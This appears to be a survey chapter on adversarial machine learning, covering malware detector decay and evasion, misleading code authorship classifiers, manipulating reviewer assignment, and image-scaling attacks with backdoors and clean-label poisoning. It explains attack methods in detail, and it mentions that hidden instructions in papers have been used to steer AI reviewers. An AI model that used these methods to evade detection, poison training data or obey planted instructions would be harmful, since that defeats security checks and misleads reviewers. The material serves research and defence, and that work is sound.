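A detector's F₁ score depends on the proportion of malicious apps in the test set, even if its detection rate and false-positive rate stay the same. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector tested on 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 9, which gives a precision of 91% and an F₁ score of 0.90. On 900 malicious and 100 harmless apps, the same detector correctly flags 810 and wrongly flags 1, and its F₁ score rises to 0.95.

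Pendlebury and colleagues chose 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin had an F₁ score of 0.91 when they split the apps randomly between training and testing, but 0.58 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following two years. The score of MaMaDroid, a detector that models which functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Its developers had reported scores of up to 0.99 in a test where 86% of the apps were malicious.

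To compare detectors as they age, *TESSERACT* introduced the area under time (AUT), which averages a score over N test periods:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

A detector with F₁ scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. Over 24 months, Drebin reached 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network with the same features as Drebin 0.64. With random splits, Drebin and the neural network seemed about equally good. In the realistic test, Drebin did better in the first few months and the network did better over the whole period, so the better choice depends on how often the operator can retrain.

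Arp and colleagues recommended frequent retraining for Drebin from the start, but in the experiments for the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), even retrained classifiers did not always perform consistently over time. Malware authors may also be able to automate some of the changes that detectors have to keep up with. In June 2026 the Berlin Machine Learning and Security research group presented a paper on using large language models to create shape-shifting malicious code.

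### The 2020 evasion contest for Windows malware

The researchers in the Android studies ran the attacks themselves, whereas Microsoft's 2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition let independent attackers try to defeat other people's detectors. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes PEberus, the TU Braunschweig entry that won the defenders' part of the contest.

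Each detector had to find at least 90% of the malware in a secret test set, with a false-positive rate of at most 1% and no more than five seconds per file. The attackers then received 50 malicious Windows programs and had to alter them to evade the detectors. For each file they submitted, they learned only whether a detector flagged it. The organisers ran the altered programs to check that they still worked.

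Some parts of a Windows program file, such as the gaps between sections and any data appended to the end, have no effect on how the program runs. Attackers can fill these places with text from harmless programs without understanding the malware's code. According to Quiring and colleagues, this was enough to evade the standard version of Ember, a well-known detector whose developers had published the features of more than a million Windows files.

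PEberus combined several defences and flagged a file if any one of them did:

- Four classifiers used different selections of the Ember features. All left out the file header, where an attacker can easily change entries such as the date, and three ignored data beyond the part of the file that Windows loads into memory.
- A further classifier was monotonic, meaning that additional features could raise its score but never lower it.
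- Fixed signatures recognised well-known malware families.
- Simple rules looked for filled gaps, unusually large amounts of appended data and duplicate sections.
- A monitor watched the sequence of submitted files for signs that someone was testing variants.

The monotonic classifier addresses the weakness in the five-feature example because it could not use the two negative weights. The malicious app would keep its score of 2.8 no matter what the attacker added. However, harmless features would no longer count in an app's favour. Pierazzi and colleagues cited earlier work on Windows malware in which monotonic classifiers had many false alarms and detected 13% less on average. The Braunschweig team therefore used theirs only as one of several defences. Combining defences can also add false alarms, and those of all components count towards the limit of 1%. Four components that each wrongly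 flag a different 0.25% of harmless files would reach that limit.

PEberus stopped most of the attacks. As the team had expected, some attackers trained their own copy of Ember and used it to look for promising changes before submitting files. A black-box attacker can also search through sequences of edits, a method the Braunschweig group had used against source-code classifiers. The contest was a more realistic test than an attack by the defence's own developers, but the attackers did not know how PEberus worked, and an adaptive attacker might have done better. The few successful attacks used obfuscation to hide malicious code from static analysis. Running the programs and observing their behaviour might have exposed it, but the team had decided against this because of the five-second limit.

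## Changing source code and papers to mislead classifiers

Learning algorithms can identify who wrote a program from stylistic habits, such as a preference for one kind of loop. This task is called code authorship attribution. Investigators can use it to trace the authors of malware, and teachers can use it to find plagiarism. It also threatens anonymous developers of anti-censorship software, who may face prosecution if they are identified. Both malware authors and these developers therefore have a reason to mislead the classifier. As with Android malware, their changes must not affect what the program does. The changes must also look natural, because people read source code.

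### How a classifier recognises a programmer

Attribution methods use three types of features. Layout features describe the indentation, the form of the comments and the position of the brackets. Lexical features count tokens, the smallest units of a programming language, such as the keyword `int` or the name of a variable. Syntactic features describe how the tokens fit together. Take this small function:

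```
int f(int a) { return a + 1; }
```

The tokens `int` and `a` each occur twice. For the syntactic features, the system builds an abstract syntax tree, as a compiler does. The function `f` is at the top, with the argument `a` on one branch and the return statement on the other. The addition is below the return statement, and `a` and `1` are below the addition. The system can then count pairs of neighbouring nodes, such as a return statement directly above an addition. A programmer who stores the sum in a variable before returning it produces a different tree, although the function computes the same result.

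Code layout is easy to disguise. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution* (2019), Quiring and colleagues trained a classifier on layout features alone. It identified 27.5% of 204 programmers, but only 4.5% after a standard formatting tool had tidied the code. They therefore excluded layout from their other experiments, which made the attacker's task harder.

The classifier learns from programs whose authors are known. For a new program x, it returns a score g_y(x) for every known author y and chooses the author with the highest score:

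f(x) = argmax_y g_y(x).

This rule always picks one of the known authors, even if somebody else wrote the program. Many systems first apply TF-IDF weighting, which gives more weight to features that are frequent in one file but rare across the collection.

Quiring and colleagues attacked two methods that were among the best at the time. Caliskan and colleagues had combined lexical and syntactic features with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that predicts the author by vote. They reported 95% accuracy for 250 programmers. Abuhamad and colleagues had used only lexical features with a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a sequence step by step. They reported 92% accuracy for 8,903 programmers.

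### Edits that preserve the program

In the threat model, the attacker has black-box access to the classifier and sees its scores for all authors, not only its decision. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to attribute the code to anyone except the real author. In a targeted attack, the attacker imitates a particular person. A malware author could use a targeted attack to blame an innocent developer.

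This attacker has trouble translating between source code (the problem space) and the classifier's feature vectors (the feature space), which Quiring and colleagues call the problem-feature space dilemma. Moving one variable declaration to another line, for example, changes several lexical and syntactic features, and TF-IDF weighting spreads the effect to others. A computed vector, in turn, may describe a syntax tree that the language does not allow. The researchers therefore edited only real code, using changes designed to preserve its behaviour, and used the classifier's scores to guide their choice of edits.

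They wrote 36 such transformations and grouped them into five families. The last two columns show how much each family contributed to successful imitations.

| Family | Transformations | Example | Share against Caliskan's method | Share against Abuhamad's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5 | Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | 8% | 10% |
| Declaration | 14 | Replace the number type `int` with the larger type `long` | 14% | 18% |
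| API | 9 | Replace C++ output commands with the C function `printf` | 30% | 20% |
| Template | 4 | Use variable names that the target author often uses | 38% | 48% |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | Add or remove optional curly brackets | 9% | 5% |

One of the paper's examples imitates a programmer who likes `while` loops and `printf`. In simplified form, the original code looks like this:

```
cout << fixed << setprecision(7);
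for (long long k = 1; k <= t; ++k) {
    // compute ans
    cout << "Case #" << k << ": " << ans << "\n";
}
```

The first transformation moves the start value of `k` in front of the loop and the increment `++k` to its end, and replaces `for` with `while`. The second replaces the output stream `cout` with `printf`:

```
long long k = 1;
while (k <= t) {
    // compute ans
    printf("Case #%lld: %.7f\n", k, ans);
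    ++k;
}
```

Even these edits need some analysis of the program. A `printf` call must specify the type of each value, so the transformation looks up the types of `k`, a long whole number (`%lld`), and `ans`, a decimal number (`%.7f`). It also has to find the last command that set the number of decimal places, here seven. Converting the `for` loop to a `while` loop requires checking the body for `continue`. After this command, a `for` loop still increases `k` before the next round, but a carelessly converted `while` loop would skip the increment and might never end.

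In the full example, the attack also introduced a new name for a data type and moved another declaration out of a loop. After these four changes, the classifier attributed the program to the target author. The attacker had never seen the target author's solution to the same task.

### Searching for a sequence of edits

A single edit often leaves the scores unchanged, so an attacker who keeps only edits with an immediate benefit can get stuck. Trying every combination is not feasible either, since 36 transformations allow about 60 million sequences of length five. Quiring and colleagues used Monte-Carlo tree search, a method known from the Go program AlphaGo. Each node of the search tree is a version of the program, and each branch is a transformation. The search repeats four steps:

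1. **Selection:** Starting from the current program, the search follows the branches to a version that it has not yet examined. It alternates between three rules, which favour the branch with the highest average score, the fewest visits or the most varied scores.
2. **Simulation:** From this version, it tries random sequences of up to five transformations and asks the classifier to score the program at the end of each sequence.
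3. **Expansion:** It adds the sequences to the tree. Sequences that begin with the same transformation share a node.
4. **Backpropagation:** It passes each score back up the tree and updates the number of visits and the list of scores at every node along the way.

Suppose the original program has a score of 0.05 for the target author. Changing the loop and then the output command raises the score to 0.60, changing the loop and then a variable name raises it to 0.30, and adding brackets raises it to 0.10. The node for the loop change now has two visits and an average of 0.45, while the node for the brackets has one visit and an average of 0.10. After a fixed number of rounds, the attack makes whichever first move has the highest average, here the loop change, and builds a new tree from there. It does so even if the loop change alone leaves the score at 0.05. The attack ends when the classifier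 attributes the program to the target author, when the scores stop improving or when the attack reaches a set limit.

### Results against the older classifiers

The experiments used 1,632 C++ programs from the 2017 Google Code Jam, a contest in which all participants solve the same tasks. Each of the 204 programmers contributed eight programs, one per task. The researchers trained the classifiers on seven tasks and tested them on the eighth, so that the classifiers could not confuse a programmer's style with the subject of a task. Without an attack, Caliskan's method correctly identified 90.4% of the programmers and Abuhamad's 88.4%.

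The untargeted attack succeeded for 99% of the correctly attributed programs, reducing the accuracy of both methods to about 1%. The programs had 74 lines on average, and in most cases the attack added, removed or changed fewer than five lines. But these edits changed about half of the features in most of the programs that evaded Caliskan's method. As with Android apps, the size of the change in feature space is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

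For the targeted attack, the researchers picked 20 programmers at random and let each imitate the other 19 on all eight tasks. When the attacker had two other programs by the target, 77% of imitations succeeded against Caliskan's method and 81% against Abuhamad's. Without these samples, the rates fell to 71% and 69%. Abuhamad's method relies heavily on names and included libraries, which are easy for an attacker to copy but harder to guess.

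All of these attacks used the real classifier's scores. In another test, the attacker trained a substitute model on other programs by the same authors and received no feedback from the real classifier. The imitation still succeeded in 52% of cases against Caliskan's method.

Fifteen students and professional computer scientists then tried to recognise the modified code. Each saw three original programs for reference and six more to judge, and knew that three of the six had been altered. They were right in 54 of 90 judgements (60%), where guessing would give 45 on average. The professionals did no better than the undergraduates. The study is too small to rule out that people notice some of the changes, but it makes reliable detection by eye unlikely.

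The transformations do not guarantee identical behaviour. One of them replaces a text object of any length with an array of fixed size, which is too small for a very long input. Quiring and colleagues ran the modified programs on the contest's test inputs, and all gave the same output as before, but these tests do not cover every possible input. Contest programs are also short, have only one author and may contain template code that the programmer never uses. The results are weaker evidence about large projects with many contributors. The classifiers also stayed the same throughout and did not learn from modified programs.

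### Tests with language models

Newer attribution methods use language models trained on large amounts of code or text. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, adapted seven code models to the task. The smallest had 125 million parameters and the largest, Code Llama, seven billion. They compared these with a 2021 neural network that learns from paths through the syntax tree.

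For the attack experiments, the researchers used a data set of 4,753 solutions by 198 authors from the programming site LeetCode. These programs are short, come in six languages and often resemble one another because a task has only a few efficient solutions. The older network identified 32% of the authors correctly, and the language models between 60% and 74%. On five other data sets, the language models averaged 96%.

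To attack the models, Dipongkor and colleagues took the 4,072 programs that at least one language model had attributed correctly. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite each program once for each of 28 instructions, many of which resemble the 2019 transformations. LeetCode accepted only 42% of the resulting 114,016 programs as correct solutions, and 35,498 remained after further checks. The attack succeeded in 15.7% to 28.7% of attempts against six of the language models, compared with 42.2% against the older network. It succeeded in 56.6% of attempts against Code Llama, possibly because the researchers had enough memory to train only 0.24% as many parameters as the model contains. The most effective edits included changing loops, changing functions, and removing comments or unused code.

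These rates are not directly comparable with the 99% from 2019, because each attempt made only one kind of change, without searching for a good combination. An attacker who can try all 28 changes needs only one to work, so the share of programs an attacker could disguise is probably higher than the success rate per attempt.

Dipongkor and colleagues also tested ALERT, an attack that renames variables and uses the model's confidence to decide which to rename first. It succeeded in 67% to 80% of cases against five of the language models, compared with 18% to 25% for unguided renaming by GPT-4o. ALERT needs access to the pretrained model the classifier is built on, which Dipongkor and colleagues consider unrealistic when the classifier runs on a remote server. However, the pretrained models in the study are public, so an attacker who guesses the right one could obtain it. The language models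 were harder to mislead with simple edits, but a guided attack removed much of that advantage.

The same study gives a possible reason why some models were easier to mislead than others. The four smallest models used many kinds of features, such as operators, types and statements, while the larger ones relied on a few. A single edit therefore left the small models with more features they could still use. DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate model, was easier to mislead than any other language model except Code Llama.

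In *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025), Choi, Tan and colleagues asked general-purpose language models with no special training for the task whether the same person had written two programs. On 200 pairs of unmodified C++ programs, GPT-4o answered correctly in up to 88.5% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in up to 89%. On code modified by the 2019 tree search, GPT-4o's best result fell to 65.5%, or 70% when the prompt warned of possible manipulation, and Gemini's fell to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

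Disguising a program's author fooled the models much more often than imitating another author did. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o recognised only 32 of 100 pairs by the same author after the attack had disguised one of the programs, but it rejected 88 of 100 attempts at imitation. Choi and colleagues describe the models as more resilient than earlier methods, but the modified programs had been designed to mislead the older classifiers. An attacker who optimised them against GPT-4o itself might do better.

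Neither study ran the full tree search against its language models, so the near-total failure of 2019 was shown only for the older classifiers. Attribution has meanwhile become easier. In another experiment by Choi and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the right author from 500 GitHub programmers in 66% of cases, given one reference program for each. It compared small groups of authors, with the winners advancing to the next round, at a cost of about $1.58 per program. A few known code samples may be enough to put developers who want to stay anonymous at risk.

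### Why anonymity is harder than misclassification

An attack can make a classifier name the wrong author without hiding the right one. Suppose the first of four programmers wrote a program, and the classifier assigns them confidences of 0.35, 0.60, 0.03 and 0.02. It wrongly names the second programmer, but anyone who sees all four values still has only two serious suspects.

In *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022) at TU Braunschweig and Ruhr University Bochum studied how to hide a program's author from classifiers. They call a program k-anonymous if the classifier gives the true author the same confidence as at least k − 1 others. Ideally, this would hold for every possible classifier, because developers rarely know which one somebody will use against them. Horlboge and colleagues proved that no general method can achieve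 it.

The proof starts by assuming that such a method exists. Take two programs by different people that always behave alike. If their anonymised versions differed anywhere, the difference could only come from the programmers' styles, and a classifier could exploit it. The method would therefore have to turn both programs into the same text. Programs that behave differently can never become the same text, because anonymisation preserves behaviour. Comparing the anonymised versions would therefore reveal whether any two programs behave alike, which no algorithm can decide in general.

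The researchers therefore defined a weaker goal that they could measure. They take the k confidences closest to that of the true author, including the author's own, and compute

u = 1 − (largest − smallest).

A value of 1 means the author is indistinguishable from the others in the group, and a value near 0 means the author stands out. In the example with four programmers and k = 3, the result is 1 − (0.60 − 0.03) = 0.43, so the disguise offers little protection.

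Horlboge and colleagues tested four ways of disguising code on 240 C programs by 30 authors, using the same two attribution methods as in 2019. Normalisation rewrites every program according to 13 fixed rules. Imitation is the 2019 attack. Stunnix and Tigress are obfuscators, tools that make code hard to understand. Stunnix mainly replaces names and constants, while Tigress also rewrites the program's structure. The table gives the share of programs attributed to the right author, first for Caliskan's method and then for Abuhamad's.

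| Technique | Classifier unaware of the disguise | Classifier retrained on disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% / 75% | – |
| Normalisation | 20% / 15% | 53% / 53% |
| Imitation | 12% / 5% | 69% / 56% |
| Stunnix | 37% / 39% | 63% / 50% |
| Tigress | 3% / 3% | 25% / 12% |

When the classifier had not been trained on disguised code, Tigress reduced attribution accuracy to the level of guessing, about 3% for 30 authors. An adaptive attacker, who retrains the classifier on disguised code to identify the developer, recovered much of the lost accuracy. Imitation gave no protection against the retrained version of Caliskan's method. The retrained figures for normalisation and imitation cover both original and disguised programs, so they may overstate how well the classifiers recognised the disguised ones. For the obfuscators, the classifiers were trained only on obfuscated code, and they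 still identified some authors even when Tigress was used.

Horlboge and colleagues then used an explanation method to find the remaining clues and removed them one by one, which eventually brought the uncertainty score close to 1. They could do this because they could see which clues the classifiers used. An anonymous developer usually doesn't know the classifier, and so can't tell which habits to hide.

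### Changing a paper to choose its reviewers

Scientific papers also pass through automatic classifiers. Large conferences use software to match each submission with suitable reviewers, because reading even the titles of 10,000 submissions would take more than eight hours at three seconds each. In *No more Reviewer #2*, Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023) showed that authors can manipulate this assignment. The work involved researchers from Bochum, Berlin and CISPA.

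The systems they studied use topic models. A topic model such as latent Dirichlet allocation treats a topic as a set of words that often occur together and describes each document as a mixture of topics. The system compares a submission's mixture with those of the reviewers' own papers. Suppose there are three topics, malware, cryptography and networks, and a submission has the mixture (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Reviewer A's papers have (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and reviewer B's have (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). If the system multiplies matching entries and adds the results, A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.17, so A is the better match. If the submitter then adds enough cryptographic vocabulary to change the submission's mixture to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), A's score falls to 0.31 and B's rises to 0.52.

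As with source code, the attacker needs a real document that produces the desired features. Eisenhofer and colleagues alternate between searching feature space for helpful changes to the words and making those changes in the paper. They can change the wording or the format of the file. A PDF can contain text that a program extracts but a reader never sees.

The researchers simulated the assignment of papers to the 165 reviewers of a real security conference. Without access to the assignment system, they could add reviewers of their choice and remove others. Reviewers' names and publications are usually public, so an attacker can train a substitute topic model on those publications. The manipulated papers remained plausible and were often indistinguishable from ordinary submissions.

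According to BIFOLD, the team proposed several countermeasures and informed the operators of assignment systems, but did not consider the underlying problem solved. For example, a system that reads the text from an image of the printed page would ignore invisible words but still read a visible paragraph with misleading vocabulary. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024) examined the related risk that authors and reviewers work together to exploit the matching.

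Language models now do some peer reviewing, which gives authors a more direct way to influence the result. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that scientists have hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to give a positive verdict. Most conferences forbid this and reject such papers if they notice. Swapping characters or replacing words with synonyms in well-chosen places can also raise the scores. The 2026 paper also reports that asking a language model once to rewrite a paper was enough to improve its scores. This method requires neither hidden text nor a search for effective edits, and no current conference policy prohibits it.

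## Image-scaling attacks

Most image classifiers accept pictures of only one size. VGG19, a standard network for object recognition, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so a program has to shrink almost every photograph before the network can process it. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker alters a large image so that shrinking it produces a different picture, which the model receives but a person checking the large image doesn't see.

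*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presented the first attack of this kind. In its main example, a 672 × 224 pixel picture of a sheep became a picture of a wolf when scaled to 224 × 224. The attack worked against the default scaling algorithms of three popular deep learning frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. The model correctly recognises the wolf in the scaled image, so even a network that resisted every change to its own inputs would give the same answer. The attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the size of the scaled image, not the model's weights or training data.

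Commercial image-recognition services keep their input size and scaling algorithm secret, but there are few possibilities to try. Xiao and colleagues assumed a square input of 201 to 300 pixels a side, two software libraries and three algorithms, giving 600 combinations. Each test image contained four hidden animals, each visible under only one combination, so 150 queries covered them all. They then hid the same picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one as a sheep or goat. Microsoft's Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. The three Chinese companies confirmed the problem and started to fix it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

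The attack has limits. If a system crops or blurs an image before scaling it, the attacker has to know how it does so and adjust for it. Some pairs of images are also unsuitable. For example, hiding a black target in a white source leaves visible dark dots.

### Why so few pixels decide the result

Quiring and colleagues at TU Braunschweig explained in 2020 why the attack works on so many different algorithms. Shrinking an image is a form of sampling, and the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem sets a condition for sampling without loss. The sampling rate f_T must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal:

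f_T ≥ 2 · f_max.

Sampling below this rate causes aliasing. A wave with 40 cycles per second, sampled 39 times per second, gives exactly the same values as a wave with one cycle per second. Aliasing is normally accidental, such as false stripes in a small picture of a patterned shirt. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker causes it deliberately by adding a fine pattern that matches the sampling rate. The pattern is hard to see at full size but makes up the whole small image.

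Scaling algorithms try to limit aliasing by averaging neighbouring pixels, an operation known as convolution. Take one row of an image that has to shrink from n to n′ pixels. The scaling ratio is β = n/n′. For each new pixel p, the algorithm places a window at position p·β in the old row and computes a weighted sum of the old pixels s(u):

d(p) = Σ w(p·β − u) · s(u), summed over all pixels u.

The function w, called the kernel, gives each old pixel a weight according to its distance from the centre of the window. The kernel's width σ is the size of the window. If σ is smaller than β, the window skips some pixels, which then don't affect the result. In one of the paper's examples, which has nine old pixels, the first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old pixels, the second new pixel is a copy of the seventh, and the other six old pixels have no effect.

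For a whole image, with horizontal and vertical values marked h and v, the share r of pixels that the algorithm uses is at most

r ≤ (σ_h · σ_v)/(β_h · β_v).

Suppose a system shrinks a picture from 896 to 224 pixels a side, so that β = 4 in both directions. With a kernel width of 1, it reads at most 6.25% of the pixels (50,176 of 802,816). A width of 2 raises the limit to 25%, and a width of 4 to 100%. The attacker can reduce this share by submitting a larger picture. At 1,792 pixels a side and a kernel width of 1, the system reads only about 1.6% of the pixels.

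The attacker starts with a source image S, which people should see, and a target image T, which the model should receive. The task is to find the smallest change Δ that produces the target after scaling:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε.

The second expression means that no pixel of the scaled image may differ from the target by more than a small tolerance ε. All pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255. With a kernel width of 1, a single pixel in each block determines the scaled value. If a 4 × 4 block has a brightness of 200 and the target requires 40, the attacker sets that pixel to 40 and leaves the other fifteen unchanged. With wider kernels, several pixels contribute to each value, and the attacker can use quadratic programming, a standard method for such problems, to find the best way to divide the change among them. Common libraries scale an image first horizontally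 and then vertically, so the attacker can undo the two steps in reverse order and solve many small problems, one per column or row, instead of one large one.

### Differences between three libraries

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of OpenCV 4.1 (used by Caffe), Pillow 6.0 (used by PyTorch) and TensorFlow 1.14's own scaling functions. The table gives the kernel widths they found.

| Algorithm | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
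|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not available | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

In OpenCV and TensorFlow, most scaling windows have a fixed width, so a large enough picture always leaves gaps between them. Pillow widens its windows as the scaling ratio grows, except in nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies single pixels. At a scaling ratio of β = 4, Pillow's bilinear window covers eight pixels in each direction, while OpenCV's covers two. Neighbouring windows in Pillow therefore overlap, and changing a pixel to alter one window's output also affects the next.

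The fixed widths can overstate how many pixels an algorithm uses. The bilinear kernel gives zero weight to any pixel exactly one step from its centre. In TensorFlow, if β is a whole number, the centre falls exactly on a pixel, so only that pixel counts. Shrinking from 896 to 224 pixels with TensorFlow's bilinear scaling therefore uses 6.25% of the pixels, not 25%. OpenCV places its windows slightly differently, so it has this weakness only when β is an odd whole number, as when shrinking from 1,120 to 224 pixels. An attacker who can choose the picture's size can therefore make bilinear scaling as weak as the weakest algorithm.

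In the versions examined, all three frameworks used bilinear scaling by default, but Pillow on its own defaulted to nearest neighbour, its only unsafe algorithm. Later work suggests that the weakness outlasted these versions. A 2023 study of detection methods still treated nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow as vulnerable, along with nearest-neighbour scaling in Pillow. In 2025 a security company built a tool that could attack OpenCV's bicubic scaling. Whether a particular system is vulnerable depends on its library version and settings as well as the algorithm.

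### Tests with VGG19 and human viewers

Quiring and colleagues drew 600 source images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and paired each with a random target from a different class. The scaling ratios ranged from 2 to 10. An attack succeeded only if VGG19 recognised the target in the scaled image and people overlooked it in the large one.

The attack passed the first test against all three libraries. Its success rate was noticeably lower only for Pillow's bilinear scaling, at 87%. In the second test, 36 participants looked at attack images and chose which of three classes they could see: the source's, the hidden target's or an unrelated one. They could choose more than one. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, they missed most of the hidden targets once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, they always noticed the target, because the wide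 windows had forced the attacker to change too many pixels to hide it. However, the hidden class was among the answers offered to the participants, and a viewer without this hint might notice less.

The researchers then tried to adapt the attack to Pillow. To keep the target image hidden, they let two pixels change freely in the calculation and all others by at most 10 brightness levels. The attack failed for all 120 image pairs with bilinear scaling. With bicubic scaling it produced the target class once, but the target image was plainly visible.

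### Two defences and what they cost

An algorithm that gives every pixel the same weight can prevent the attack. Area scaling does this by replacing each block of pixels with its average. In the earlier example, the attacker needed to change one pixel to lower a 4 × 4 block from 200 to 40. Under area scaling, the sum of the sixteen values has to fall from 3,200 to 640. Even with black pixels, the attacker must change thirteen of the sixteen, which leaves hardly anything of the source.

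Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against area scaling. The first spread small changes over the whole block, while the second changed as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the target class but left the target visible in every image. The second attack typically altered about half of the pixels, and never fewer than 28%. Choosing a source that already resembled the target helped somewhat but did not hide the attack.

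Area scaling is slower than nearest-neighbour scaling and can blur details that a classifier needs. The attacker's pixels also remain in the average. They no longer produce the target class, but they can add enough noise to make the classifier get the original class wrong.

The second defence repairs the image before scaling. A selective median filter replaces each pixel that the scaling algorithm will use with the median of its surroundings. The window measures 2β_h × 2β_v pixels, and the filter ignores the pixels in it that the algorithm will use, since the attacker may have changed them. With β = 4 and a kernel width of 1, the window has 64 pixels, of which 60 remain for the median. If the attacker has set the central pixel to 40 and its neighbours have values around 200, the filter sets it back to about 200. To keep the value at 40, the attacker would have to change roughly half of the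 neighbours.

The filter stopped all the ordinary attacks. It also restored VGG19's original prediction in at least 99.6% of the attacked images and left the prediction unchanged for about 99% of harmless ones. Its computing time grows with the square of the scaling ratio. A faster variant picks a random neighbour instead of the median, but it restored the prediction in only 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the algorithm. Both filters were almost ten times faster than VGG19 itself, so the added time matters mainly for systems with small models or strict time limits.

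An adaptive attacker also changes the neighbouring pixels. The filter withstood this until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, though changing 20% already left clear traces. In a second test with human viewers, participants noticed the attack in the vast majority of cases. In the rest, the picture was so distorted that they had trouble recognising some of the content.

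Quiring and colleagues claimed that their defence prevents all possible variants of the attack, but their proof does not establish this. They proved that their adaptive attack makes the smallest possible change if the windows do not overlap, but the filter's windows do overlap. They also noted that the change needed depends on the two pictures, so they could not give a minimum that holds for every pair. The evidence for the filter is still unusually good for this field, because scaling, unlike a neural network, is a short, fixed calculation that researchers can analyse completely.

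### Hiding backdoors and poisoned images

An attacker can also use image scaling to tamper with training data. In earlier backdoor attacks, the trigger was a patch that anyone looking through the training images could find. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) hid the patch so that it appeared only after scaling.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with the pictures enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels. The classifier then shrank them to 32 × 32 with TensorFlow's bilinear algorithm. The trigger was a black square in the lower left corner. When 5% of the training pictures contained it, the classifier assigned almost every test picture with the square to the attacker's chosen class, while accuracy on normal pictures barely changed. Hiding the square through scaling did not reduce the success rate.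 However, the conditions suited the attacker, because TensorFlow uses only one pixel in 64 at a whole-number ratio of 8.

Where an attacker has to hide the trigger depends on the threat model. If a company pays a contractor to train its model, the contractor controls the training data and only has to hide the trigger later, in the pictures submitted to the finished model. An insider who can add training pictures but not control the training has to hide it in the data. The trigger can then be a real object, such as a sticker on a road sign. The model learns to react to it from the hidden squares, and the attacker needs no scaling attack later.

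The second experiment used clean-label poisoning, in which every training picture keeps its correct label. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one particular picture Z of a dog as a cat. The attacker mixes a faint copy of Z into many pictures X of cats:

T = 0.3 · Z + 0.7 · X.

The dog is normally still faintly visible in these pictures. Quiring and Rieck used each mixture as the target of a scaling attack, with the clean picture of the cat as the source, so the large training picture showed only a cat. Success rates were slightly lower than with the visible mixture, but the added content was harder to find than the black square because the faint dog was spread over the whole picture, while the square left a patch of unusual noise in one corner.

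The detection methods available at the time helped little. Xiao and colleagues had suggested shrinking a suspicious picture, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original, for example by counting how many pixels have each brightness. Comparing brightness counts caught 94.5% of the clean-label pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it failed for backdoors because a small square hardly changes the counts. When Quiring and Rieck adjusted the brightness of the hidden content to match the source, it also caught far fewer clean-label pictures.

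### Detecting a manipulated image

A defence that silently repairs images does not reveal attacks. The operator of a public image collection may want to know about them, and so may a company that can't change the scaling in software it has bought. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) compared two general approaches to detection in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*.

The first approach looks at the frequency domain. The attacker changes pixels at regular intervals, which produces peaks in the frequency spectrum. The defender knows the size of the scaled image and can calculate where these peaks must lie. For a picture scaled down to 224 × 224 pixels, they appear at multiples of 224 from the centre of the spectrum. An earlier method counted peaks and performed no better than guessing, because regular patterns in harmless pictures, such as the bars of a car's radiator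 grille, also produce peaks. The new methods measure either how strong the spectrum is at the expected positions (peak spectrum) or how far the strongest peaks lie from those positions (peak distance).

The second approach works directly on the pixels. It applies the selective median filter and compares the result with the original picture. If the filter changes the picture a lot, someone has probably manipulated the pixels that the scaling algorithm uses. For small triggers, the detector compares each part of the picture separately.

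The researchers tested the methods on 585 attack images for each combination of algorithm and library, with an equal number of harmless images. They set the thresholds for a false-positive rate of about 1%. The last column of the table is calculated from the methods' accuracies and false-positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy, whole image replaced | Accuracy, small black square | Share of black squares found |
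|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 81% | 63% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 90% | 81% |
| Median filter, whole image | 99.8% | 50% | 1% |
| Median filter, separate parts | 96.5% | 76% | 54% |

The paper's introduction reports a detection rate of 90% for small changes with the frequency approach and at least three in four attacks detected with the pixel approach. These figures are accuracies, which also count the harmless images that a method correctly lets through. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 50% on this test. The methods therefore miss more hidden triggers than the introduction suggests. Combining peak spectrum with the median filter on separate parts raised the share of triggers found to 86%, at a false-positive rate of 2%.

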